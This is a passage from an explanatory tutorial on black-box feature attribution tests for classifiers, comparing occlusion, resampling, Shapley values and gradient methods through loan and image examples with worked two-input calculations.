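# Black-box interventional tests of feature attribution for classifiers: occlusion, resampling and counterfactual editing compared

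## What a black-box test of feature influence measures

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. It may label a photograph as a cat or a dog, or a loan application as likely or unlikely to end in repayment. Most classifiers now learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule can be a formula with millions of numbers, none of which a person could identify as a reason for the result. Feature attribution techniques try to recover something close to reasons by giving every factor in the input a number, called its attribution. A factor is any part or property of the input whose influence is in question, such as a patch of pixels, a word, a column in a table or the tone of a letter.

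The most direct way to get such a number is an experiment in which a tester changes one factor, runs the classifier again and compares the two outputs. The change is called an intervention because the tester makes it deliberately, rather than finding two inputs in the data that already differ. The test is called black-box because the tester doesn't need to look inside the classifier.

Suppose a lender uses a classifier that reads a form (income, outstanding debt, years in the current job) and a short letter about what the money is for, and returns the probability that the applicant will default, or fail to repay. How much the debt mattered for one particular applicant depends on several decisions the tester has to make. One is which scale to use for the output, which people often choose without noticing.

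### Probabilities, logits and log-odds

Internally, a classifier like the lender's usually computes an unbounded score, the logit, and then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. With two classes, the logit equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. With more classes, each class has its own logit, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to 1.

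The same intervention can have a large effect in log-odds and a small one in probability. Suppose that adding a missed payment to the form raises the log-odds of default by 1. For an applicant who starts at log-odds 0, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73. For an applicant who starts at 4, it goes from 0.982 to 0.993. An auditor working in log-odds would report equal effects, while an auditor working in probabilities would report an effect about twenty times as large for the first applicant. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also shows a data-set summary in which the most important features rank differently on the two scales.

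When a test runs the classifier many times and takes the mean, the result also depends on whether it averages log-odds or probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds is 0 or 4 with equal chance. The mean log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.74, which corresponds to a log-odds of about 1.05.

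Researchers disagree about whether to use logits or probabilities. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends logits because most attribution methods assume that contributions are additive, and probabilities are not. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that the probability is the intended output, since training compares probabilities with the right answers, and that the logit is only an intermediate step. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) points out a practical problem with logits when there are many classes, because a region can get credit for raising one class's logit even if it also supports a rival class. For example, if covering a patch lowers the "cat" logit by 1 and the "dog" logit by 2, the patch seems to favour "cat", yet covering it makes "cat" more probable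 relative to "dog".

For a two-class decision, log-odds seem better for comparing a factor's influence across applicants, because they do not shrink effects when the probability is near 0 or 1. If the lender sets interest rates directly from the probability, an applicant who wants to know how much her debt raised her rate needs the change in probability.

### Who has only the inputs and outputs

A tester with black-box access can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the classifier's weights (the learned numbers), activations (the intermediate results) or gradients (the derivatives of the output with respect to the input). Anyone who uses a classifier through an API, an interface that accepts queries over a network and returns answers, has this kind of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists firms hired by the developer, regulators, journalists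 and non-profits as outside auditors of AI systems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of January 2024, the publicly known voluntary audits of proprietary state-of-the-art systems had relied mainly on queries.

Cen and Alur want every auditor to have at least black-box access. Queries expose no trade secrets, the same test still works after the developer has rebuilt the model, and the auditor is certainly observing the behaviour of the system itself. Casper and colleagues stress the weaknesses of black-box access, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum. Results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also regard explanations from black-box methods alone as often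 unreliable.

Both papers class access to probabilities as "grey-box", a halfway category. That makes sense for a chatbot, whose visible output is text, but a classifier's API often returns the probability itself, which a tester can convert to log-odds with the formula above. If the API returns only "approve" or "refuse", the tester cannot detect any effect too small to flip the decision.

### Three ways to intervene on a loan application

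Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 a year and owes 20,000, and the classifier returns a default probability of 0.40. Occlusion deletes the debt or replaces it with a fixed reference value. If the tester enters zero and the output falls to 0.25, occlusion attributes 0.15 to the debt. Entering the average debt of all applicants would probably give a smaller number, because the comparison is then with a typical borrower. A lender that must give reasons for a refusal may instead want to compare the applicant with one who passes. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* examines an attribution for this purpose that replaces removed values with those of such a reference applicant.

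Resampling avoids the choice of a single reference value. In marginal resampling, the tester draws debts at random from the lender's files, runs the classifier with each one, and averages the outputs. Some draws will produce odd combinations, such as an income of 30,000 with a debt of 900,000. Such an input is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the output for it may be a poor guide to how the classifier normally behaves. Conditional resampling tries to avoid this problem by drawing only debts that are plausible given the rest of the form, which requires a model of what is plausible. It also measures something slightly different, closer to what the debt figure adds once the rest of the form is known.

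Neither procedure is much use for the tone of the applicant's letter, since there is no tone column to blank out or redraw. The tester can instead make a counterfactual edit, in which a person or a language model rewrites the letter to sound calm instead of desperate without changing any facts. The resulting change in output is the concept effect of tone for this applicant. Averaging over many letters gives the effect for the classifier in general. The main weakness is that the rewrite may change more than tone. If the calmer version also drops a remark about a lost job, the edit has made an off-target change, and the difference in output mixes the effect of tone with the effect of unemployment.

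### One decision or a whole data set

The refused applicant wants to know about her own form, while a regulator is more likely to ask how heavily the classifier relies on debt across all applicants. These tasks are usually called local and global interpretability, and answering one question does not answer the other in any simple way. If a calm tone raises the default probability by 0.1 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest, the average effect is zero, although tone affected everyone. Averaging the absolute values of the effects would show that tone has an influence, but not in which direction.

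Global tests can also measure how many more mistakes the classifier makes once a factor is removed. This requires the true outcomes, which an outside auditor may not have. The result can differ from that of a test on outputs, because a factor that changes predictions without making them more accurate will greatly affect individual applicants but hardly affect the error rate.

### The three choices of Covert, Lundberg and Lee

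*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classes 26 existing methods as removal-based explanations, which quantify the impact of removing groups of features from a model. Three choices specify each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results.

Ways to remove a factor include replacing it with zeros or grey pixels, blurring it, resampling it from its marginal or conditional distribution, and training separate models without it. A black-box tester cannot retrain the classifier, and retraining would not show how much the original relied on the factor. A new model without the debt column might use income instead and perform just as well, even if the original relied heavily on debt. For proper removal, Covert and colleagues require that the factor's original value no longer affect the output. Blurring fails this condition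 because a large shape, such as a mountain, remains visible.

The behaviour can be the classifier's output for one input (as a probability or log-odds), the size of the error on that input, or the error over a whole data set. The simplest way to summarise influence is to remove one factor at a time and record each change. This misses factors that provide the same information. If the form and the letter both state the income, removing only one may change nothing.

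The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with this by averaging a factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. The averaging only summarises contributions, so the method still needs a rule for what stands in for the factors not yet added. For a form with 20 entries, removing factors one at a time takes 20 altered versions of the input, whereas an exact Shapley calculation has to consider every subset of the entries, of which there are more than a million. An auditor who pays by the query therefore has to approximate the Shapley value.

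The table shows how five of the 26 methods fit the scheme. KernelSHAP is a common way to approximate Shapley values, and RISE, a method for images, hides many random combinations of patches.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Output for one input | Remove one factor at a time |
| Prediction Difference Analysis | Conditional resampling | Output for one input | Remove one factor at a time |
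| Permutation test | Marginal resampling | Error over a data set | Remove one factor at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal resampling | Output for one input | Shapley value |
| RISE | Zeros | Output for one input | Mean output when the factor is visible |

The options for each choice can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by doing so. Comparing two methods choice by choice helps explain why they disagree. Occlusion and Prediction Difference Analysis differ only in what they substitute for the removed features, so a disagreement between them must come from the substitute values. Occlusion and a permutation test differ in both how they remove features and which behaviour they measure, so either difference could cause a disagreement.

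Counterfactual editing does not quite fit the scheme because it doesn't remove anything. A letter always has some tone, and the edit replaces one tone with another. The tester still has to choose a behaviour and a summary.

Unlike black-box tests, gradient-based attributions need access to the model's internals. They use the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which measure how fast the output changes when each input value changes very slightly. Integrated gradients, a well-known version, adds up these derivatives along a straight line from a reference value to the actual input.

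### Influence on the output and influence in the world

These interventions change the entries on an applicant's form, not the applicant's circumstances. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of a person or object from the inputs that an algorithm receives. The two normally match, but in a test the tester changes the input while the true feature stays the same. Because the inputs cause the output by construction, the test is a causal experiment on the classifier and requires no theory of why people default or fall ill.

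A black-box test measures a feature's influence on the classifier's prediction, which can differ from its effect on the real outcome. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) separates predictors that cause the disease from predictors that the disease causes. Swollen ankles are of the second kind. Deleting them from a patient's record might sharply lower the predicted risk, but reducing the swelling with a stocking would not change the condition of the heart. Conversely, *FADO* (2026) gives an example of a feature with a low Shapley-based attribution whose manipulation would have a large effect on the real outcome.

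Loans have the same problem, and there the attribution may not even predict the classifier's next output for the applicant, let alone whether she will repay. If she really paid off her debt, her savings would probably shrink too, so a form that asked about savings would change in two places, while the test changed only one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the confusion of attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. The documentation of SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, includes an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, that warns against this confusion.

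The choice of method should depend on which of these things one wants to know. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* In the first, they trained a linear model to predict loan default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked features to their averages, one at a time, and measured the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster when the Shapley values came from marginal resampling than when they came from conditional resampling. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average. The second experiment used gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000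 genes. Conditional resampling recovered more of the 40, because it spreads credit over genes that vary together, including genes the fitted model had ignored. This helps a biologist looking for candidate genes to test, but the same behaviour would mislead a loan applicant who wants to know which features the bank's model used.

Researchers usually judge attributions by faithfulness, which is how well they match what actually changes the classifier's output. Faithfulness concerns only the model, so a high score for swollen ankles can be faithful and still be bad medical advice. Even by this standard, the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Sarpong and Commey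 conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. The comparison does not show users which method to trust, but with a classifier small enough to work through by hand, they can trace each disagreement to the assumption behind it.

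## Every method applied by hand to a two-input classifier

Suppose the lender's classifier takes only two yes/no entries. Entry x₁ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, x₂ is 1 if her debt is above a limit, and the output f(x₁, x₂) is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. This applicant has both problems, so her input is (1,1). The reference input is (0,0), an applicant with neither problem. An OR classifier refuses anyone with at least one problem, while an AND classifier refuses only people with both. Both classifiers refuse this applicant, and an attribution method has to divide responsibility for the refusal between x₁ and x₂.

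In a third case, x₁ and x₂ both record the same missed payment, so they are always equal. The classifier uses only x₁, so its formula is f = x₁.

Resampling also depends on how common each input is. For OR and AND, we assume the four combinations are equally common, so the entries are independent. For the duplicated input, only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, each half the time.

### Changing one entry at a time

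For a real input x, and with rᵢ for the reference value of entry i, the occlusion score is

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

- OR: f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁, and by symmetry 0 for x₂.
- AND: f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 0 = 1 for x₁, and likewise 1 for x₂.
- Duplicated input: 1 − 0 = 1 for x₁, and 1 − 1 = 0 for x₂.

With OR, neither fault seems to matter, because the other is enough for a refusal. With AND, each fault gets credit for the whole refusal, so the attributions add up to 2 although the output only went from 0 to 1.

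For marginal resampling, Xᵢ is a random draw of entry i and E is the mean over the draws:

marginalᵢ = f(x) − E[f(x with xᵢ replaced by Xᵢ)]

Half the draws are 0 and half are 1. For OR, both draws leave the output at 1, so each entry gets 1 − 1 = 0. For AND, redrawing either input gives a mean output of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so each entry gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the duplicated input, x₁ gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. The calculation for x₁ uses the input (0,1), which never occurs in the data.

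Conditional resampling uses the same formula but draws Xᵢ from its distribution given the other entries. This doesn't change the results for OR and AND, because their entries are independent. For the duplicated input, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so every draw of x₁ is 1 and its attribution is 1 − 1 = 0. Entry x₂ also gets 0. The method assigns 0 even to the only entry the classifier uses, because the other entry determines its value.

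### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value starts from a value function v(S), the output when the classifier "knows" only the entries in the set S. With n entries, the attribution of entry i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S without i, and |S| is the number of entries in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the entries in S come before i. With two entries, each can come first or second, so the formula becomes

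φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

When v is defined by the reference value, the second bracket is the occlusion score. Occlusion is therefore the term of the average in which the entry is added last, and it can differ from the average even when the entries are independent.

Sarpong and Commey list three common value functions. The simplest sets the missing entries to their reference values. The other two fill them with draws from the marginal or conditional distribution and average the outputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational.

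With the reference value 0, the calculations are as follows.

- OR: v(∅) = 0 and the other three values are 1. So φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5, and φ₂ is the same.
- AND: v({1,2}) = 1 and the other three values are 0. So φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5, and φ₂ is the same.
- Duplicated input: v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 1. So φ₁ = ½(1) + ½(1) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0) + ½(0) = 0.

OR and AND get the same numbers, but the credit is assigned differently within each ordering. With OR, the first fault causes the refusal and receives all the credit, whereas with AND the second fault does.

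Random draws change v(∅) to the average output over all applicants. For OR, that average is 0.75 and the other three values are still 1, so each entry gets ½(0.25) + ½(0) = 0.125. For AND, the values are v(∅) = 0.25, v({1}) = v({2}) = 0.5 and v({1,2}) = 1, so each entry gets ½(0.25) + ½(0.5) = 0.375. The OR attributions are small because the classifier refuses three in four applicants, so the two entries share only 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

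Marginal and conditional draws give different results for the duplicated input. With both, v(∅) = 0.5 and v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 1. If only x₂ = 1 is known, marginal draws make x₁ equal to 1 half the time, so v({2}) = 0.5. This gives φ₁ = ½(0.5) + ½(0.5) = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0. Conditional draws always make x₁ equal to 1, so v({2}) = 1. Then φ₁ = ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25, and φ₂ = 0.25 as well. The classifier never uses x₂, but x₂ gets half the credit because it predicts x₁, which the classifier does use. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault or the purpose of conditional draws.

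### Gradients and the space between 0 and 1

The gradient attribution of entry i is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input. Integrated gradients averages that derivative along the straight line from r to x and multiplies by the distance the entry travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. A rule defined only at 0 and 1 has no derivatives, so we have to extend it to the values in between. The usual extensions are x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for OR and x₁x₂ for AND.

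For OR, ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 − x₂, which is 0 at (1,1). Both inputs equal α along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), so integrated gradients gives ∫(1 − α)dα = 0.5. For AND, ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂, which is 1 at (1,1), and integrated gradients gives ∫α dα = 0.5. For each function, x₂ gets the same values as x₁. For f = x₁, the derivatives are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ everywhere, so the gradient and integrated gradients both return those values.

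*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) rewrites occlusion as an average derivative too, which helps explain why it disagrees with integrated gradients. Occlusion averages the derivative while one entry moves and the others keep their real values. For OR, x₂ stays at 1, and the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 throughout. Integrated gradients moves both entries together, so it passes through inputs where x₁ still has some effect.

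Gradient results also depend on the extension. Adding the term 3x₁x₂(1 − x₁) to the OR formula leaves all four outputs unchanged, because the term is zero whenever each input is 0 or 1. But along the line, it subtracts 0.5 from the integral for x₁ and adds 0.5 to the integral for x₂, so integrated gradients gives 0 and 1. The plain gradient at (1,1) becomes −3 and 0. If the extension is the maximum of x₁ and x₂, the derivatives do not exist on the line, because the function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂.

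A trained neural network also gives outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, but if every training example had only 0s and 1s in these entries, training did not directly constrain those outputs. Occlusion, resampling and Shapley values use only the four outputs that the lender could see, so they don't depend on the values in between.

### The results in one table

Each cell gives the attribution of x₁ and then of x₂. The last column gives the number of queries for n entries, where m is the number of random draws and k the number of steps along the line. A "pass" means computing the output and all its derivatives once.

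| Method | OR | AND | Duplicated input, f = x₁ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | n + 1 queries |
| Marginal resampling | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | nm + 1 queries |
| Conditional resampling | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | nm + 1 queries |
| Shapley, reference 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 2ⁿ queries |
| Shapley, marginal | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.5, 0 | up to 2ⁿm queries |
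| Shapley, conditional | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.25, 0.25 | up to 2ⁿm queries |
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | k passes |

The occlusion row shows whether clearing one fault would get an applicant the loan, which it would under AND but not under OR. Shapley values with reference 0 and integrated gradients give the two classifiers identical attributions, so they do not make this distinction. Clearing both faults reverses the OR classifier's decision, so the zeros in the OR column do not mean that it ignores them.

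### Why the methods agree on linear models

In a linear model, f = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, changing xᵢ from 0 to its real value adds aᵢxᵢ to the output whatever the other entries are. Occlusion measures that amount directly, and the Shapley value averages it over all orders of adding the entries. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is aᵢ everywhere, so integrated gradients also gives aᵢxᵢ. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) states as a proposition that, for a linear model and a reference of zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and "gradient × input" (the derivative multiplied by the entry's value) all equal the exact Shapley value.

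The plain gradient differs from the other methods because it leaves out xᵢ. In an example from the 2017 paper by Ancona and colleagues, investments of x₁ and x₂ dollars grow into a total capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000. The other methods measure these contributions.

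Using random draws changes the comparison point. With marginal draws it becomes the average entry, as in the LendingClub experiment, so one-at-a-time resampling and the Shapley value both give 0.5 and 0 for the duplicated input. With conditional draws, the two methods disagree even in this linear case. One-at-a-time resampling gives 0 and 0, while the Shapley value gives 0.25 and 0.25.

The same 2017 paper proves that only linear models produce full agreement, using a property it calls sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every group of n entries, their attributions add up to the change in output from removing the whole group. Occlusion always satisfies it for single entries, and integrated gradients for the complete set. No method in the comparison satisfies it for every group size unless the model is linear. With OR, for example, removing x₁ or x₂ alone changes the output by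 0, but removing both changes it by 1, so no pair of attributions can match all three changes.

### The Shapley axioms

Supporters of Shapley values usually argue from axioms, properties that any fair division of credit should have. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the actual output and the output at the starting point. The null player axiom gives zero credit to an entry that does not affect the output. Symmetry gives equal credit to entries with interchangeable roles. Linearity requires that if one model is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Ancona and colleagues add continuity, under which nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions, and state that only Shapley values satisfy all five.

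These axioms determine the reference-0 row of the table without the formula. In OR and AND, the entries are interchangeable and the total to explain is 1, so each gets 0.5 by symmetry and completeness. In f = x₁, x₂ gets 0 by the null player axiom, so x₁ gets 1 by completeness. We can check the OR result by linearity. Since OR equals x₁ + x₂ − AND, its attributions should be (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5), which matches. Occlusion fails completeness on both OR and AND.

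However, the uniqueness holds only for a given value function, and the table has three Shapley rows that are all justified by the same axioms. The conditional version gives 0.25 to x₂ although f does not depend on it. x₂ is a null player in f but not in v, because learning x₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Anyone who defends conditional Shapley values with the null player axiom therefore has to specify whether the axiom applies to v or f.

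### Query counts and KernelSHAP

For the two-entry classifier, occlusion takes three queries and the exact Shapley value takes four, so the number of queries hardly matters. It does matter for longer forms, and Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit for calculating exact Shapley values at 20 to 25 entries.

A tester can approximate the Shapley value by drawing random orders of the n entries. For each order, the tester starts from the reference, switches the entries to their real values one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. Each order takes n + 1 queries. The average over orders is an unbiased estimate of the exact value and approaches it as more orders are drawn. Ancona and colleagues warn that this requires thousands of model evaluations when there are many entries.

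KernelSHAP instead treats the problem as a regression. It draws subsets S, queries the model to estimate v(S) for each, and fits the sum φ₀ + Σφᵢ over the entries in S to the results. A subset of size s gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The empty and the full set would have infinite weight, so the fit has to match them exactly. For OR with reference 0, this means that φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The two single-entry subsets have equal weights and v = 1, so the regression minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (1 − φ₂)². The minimum is at 0.5 each, the exact Shapley value.

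The regression always returns the exact value when it includes every subset. Using only a sample of the subsets saves computation, and those with the largest weights matter most. With 20 entries, a subset of size 1 has a weight of 0.05, while one of size 10 has a weight of about one millionth. Ancona and colleagues note that KernelSHAP can also add a penalty that favours small coefficients, which reduces the number of samples needed but biases the result.

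SHAP's approximation of Shapley values can be poor. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on a class of Boolean circuits for which the exact values can be computed quickly. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order. The exact calculation assumed that all inputs were equally common, so part of the disagreement may come from the data rather than from sampling error.

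Computing gradients takes few passes through the model, but a tester with black-box access cannot compute them directly. She can estimate them by changing each entry very slightly in turn, which takes n + 1 queries per point for n entries. This works only if the interface accepts fractional values such as 0.999, which a yes/no form would reject.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a method satisfying two seemingly minimal requirements, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing when someone uses it to infer how a model behaves, if the possible models form a moderately rich class. Neural networks easily meet this richness condition, and both SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear.

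An example with a single input between 0 and 1 shows how this can happen. The reference is 0 and the actual input is 0.5. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.25, then falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 0.75. Both models output 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0 at the reference, so every complete method gives the input an attribution of 0.5 in both. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B, so nobody could tell from the attribution which way the output would move. If the method is also linear, the same construction works with several inputs for models that are sums of one-input parts.

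The theorem requires that the model's output can vary freely between the reference and the input, but an entry that can only be 0 or 1 has no values in between. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result for continuous inputs, and for SHAP only with marginal draws, so it does not strictly apply to the table above. The table still shows a similar problem, since two complete and linear methods give OR and AND identical attributions even though the two respond differently to the removal of one fault. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that a rich class contains models on which the inference fails, but how often trained classifiers resemble those models is an empirical question.

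Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. For example, to find out whether the output rises when income rises a little, the tester can try many slightly higher incomes. Direct querying can also fail, since random probes can miss behaviour confined to a very small region. Occlusion is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It is a direct query about one particular change, and it is reliable as long as the tester draws conclusions only about that change.

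Later work has mostly extended the negative result. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if she knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as shallow trees for SHAP, or small gradients and little curvature for gradient explanations. Explanations can also be made informative by guaranteeing that they hold for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. A black-box tester can collect some evidence of this by repeating the test on similar applicants, but cannot guarantee it from a sample.

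*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated functions and suggest no clear way forward. It presents an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for attributions to groups. The OR classifier shows why group attributions are appealing, since removing both faults together gives the pair an attribution of 1.

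*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) analyses a further difficulty with correlated features. If two features carry the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. In the duplicated-input case, retraining might produce f = x₂ instead of f = x₁. Every applicant would get the same decision, but the occlusion scores would change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Each pair of scores is faithful to its own model, so a regulator should not take either as a fact about lending.

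### Huang and Marques-Silva's objection

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley scores by comparing them with a logical definition of relevance. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would remove that guarantee. They found classifiers in which relevant features have a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant features have a nonzero one.

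Marques-Silva's later paper with Létoffé and Huang has an example with two inputs. The model in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, outputs numbers instead of classes: f(0,0) = −0.5, f(0,1) = 1.5, and f(1,0) = f(1,1) = 1. At the input (1,1), x₁ = 1 guarantees the output 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four inputs are equally common, then v(∅) = 0.75, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1.25 and v({1,2}) = 1. The Shapley values are

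φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0
φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

All of the attribution goes to x₂, which is irrelevant here, and none to x₁, which settles the output. The score for x₁ is zero because x₁ raises the expected output when it comes first and lowers it by the same amount when it comes second. The 0.25 for x₂ arises only when x₂ comes first, while x₁ is still unknown and might be 0, which would make x₂ matter a great deal. One-at-a-time tests do better here. Occlusion gives x₁ a score of −0.5, marginal resampling gives it −0.25, and both give x₂ a score of 0.

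Classifiers with yes/no outputs have the same problem. Huang and Marques-Silva consider the rule "x₁ and x₂, or not-x₁ and x₃" at the input (1,0,1). Because x₁ is 1, the output doesn't depend on x₃. With uniform inputs, the Shapley value of x₃ is still 0.125, all of it from orders in which x₃ is added before x₁. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such Boolean functions exist for any number of features.

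This is a good reason not to tell a refused applicant that the entry with the highest Shapley value decided her case. It is a weaker objection for someone who wants an average over situations in which the other entries might have been different, because x₃ matters in some of those. Occlusion also fails the logical standard. In the OR case, each fault alone guarantees the refusal, so both are relevant, but occlusion gives both zero.

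*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula, and Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with a value function based on logical explanations. A simple function of this kind sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the entries in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, it correctly gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, although it still gives 0.5 to every entry in both OR and AND. A guarantee is hard to verify with black-box queries because it must hold for every possible combination of the other entries. On a form with 20 yes/no entries, checking a single set of five takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 queries. Testing a random sample of these combinations can disprove the guarantee by finding an exception, but it can't prove that there are no exceptions.

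## Occlusion: covering parts of photographs and deleting words

The two-entry form had an obvious reference value, because 0 meant the applicant did not have the problem, but photographs have no such value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and setting some of them to zero puts a black shape in the picture instead of leaving a gap. Anyone who tests an image classifier by occlusion therefore has to decide what to put over the hidden part and how much of the picture to hide at once.

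### A grey square on a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran one of the earliest tests of this kind. Their classifier was a convolutional network, a neural network that slides small learned filters across the image. They had trained it on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and wanted to know whether it located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. The procedure has four steps:

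1. Run the classifier on the whole photograph and record the probability of the true class.
2. Put a grey square in the top left corner, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
3. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole photograph.
4. Draw the probabilities as a map with one point for each position of the square.

Low points on the map mark where the square lowered the probability of the correct label the most. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable label at each position. When the face was hidden and the ball was visible, that label was "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, hiding the wheel had the largest effect, although the strongest internal feature responded to text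 on the bodywork. Finding that feature required access to the network's activations, so a black-box tester would have found only the wheel, which is the right answer to the question of what the output depended on.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects. Their three photographs support this in those cases, but they can't show how often the network relies on the background.

### Patch size, stride and colour

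For a photograph W pixels wide and high, a square k pixels wide and a stride of s, the number of positions is

(⌊(W − k)/s⌋ + 1)²

where the brackets mean rounding down. With W = 224 and k = 32, a stride of 32 takes 49 queries, a stride of 8 takes 625 and a stride of 1 takes 37,249.

If the stride is too long, there may be no single query in which the square covers the whole of a feature. Suppose the classifier relies on a dog's eye that is 16 pixels wide. With a 32-pixel square and a stride of 32, the eye may lie half under one square and half under the next. Away from the edges of the photograph, a square k pixels wide is certain to cover the whole of a feature w pixels wide at some position if the stride is at most k − w + 1, which is 17 here. A short stride avoids the gaps, but the map is still less sharp than it looks. With a stride of 1, the square overlaps the eye at 47 consecutive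 positions along a row, so the affected area on the map is about three times as wide as the eye. A 64-pixel square widens it to 79 positions.

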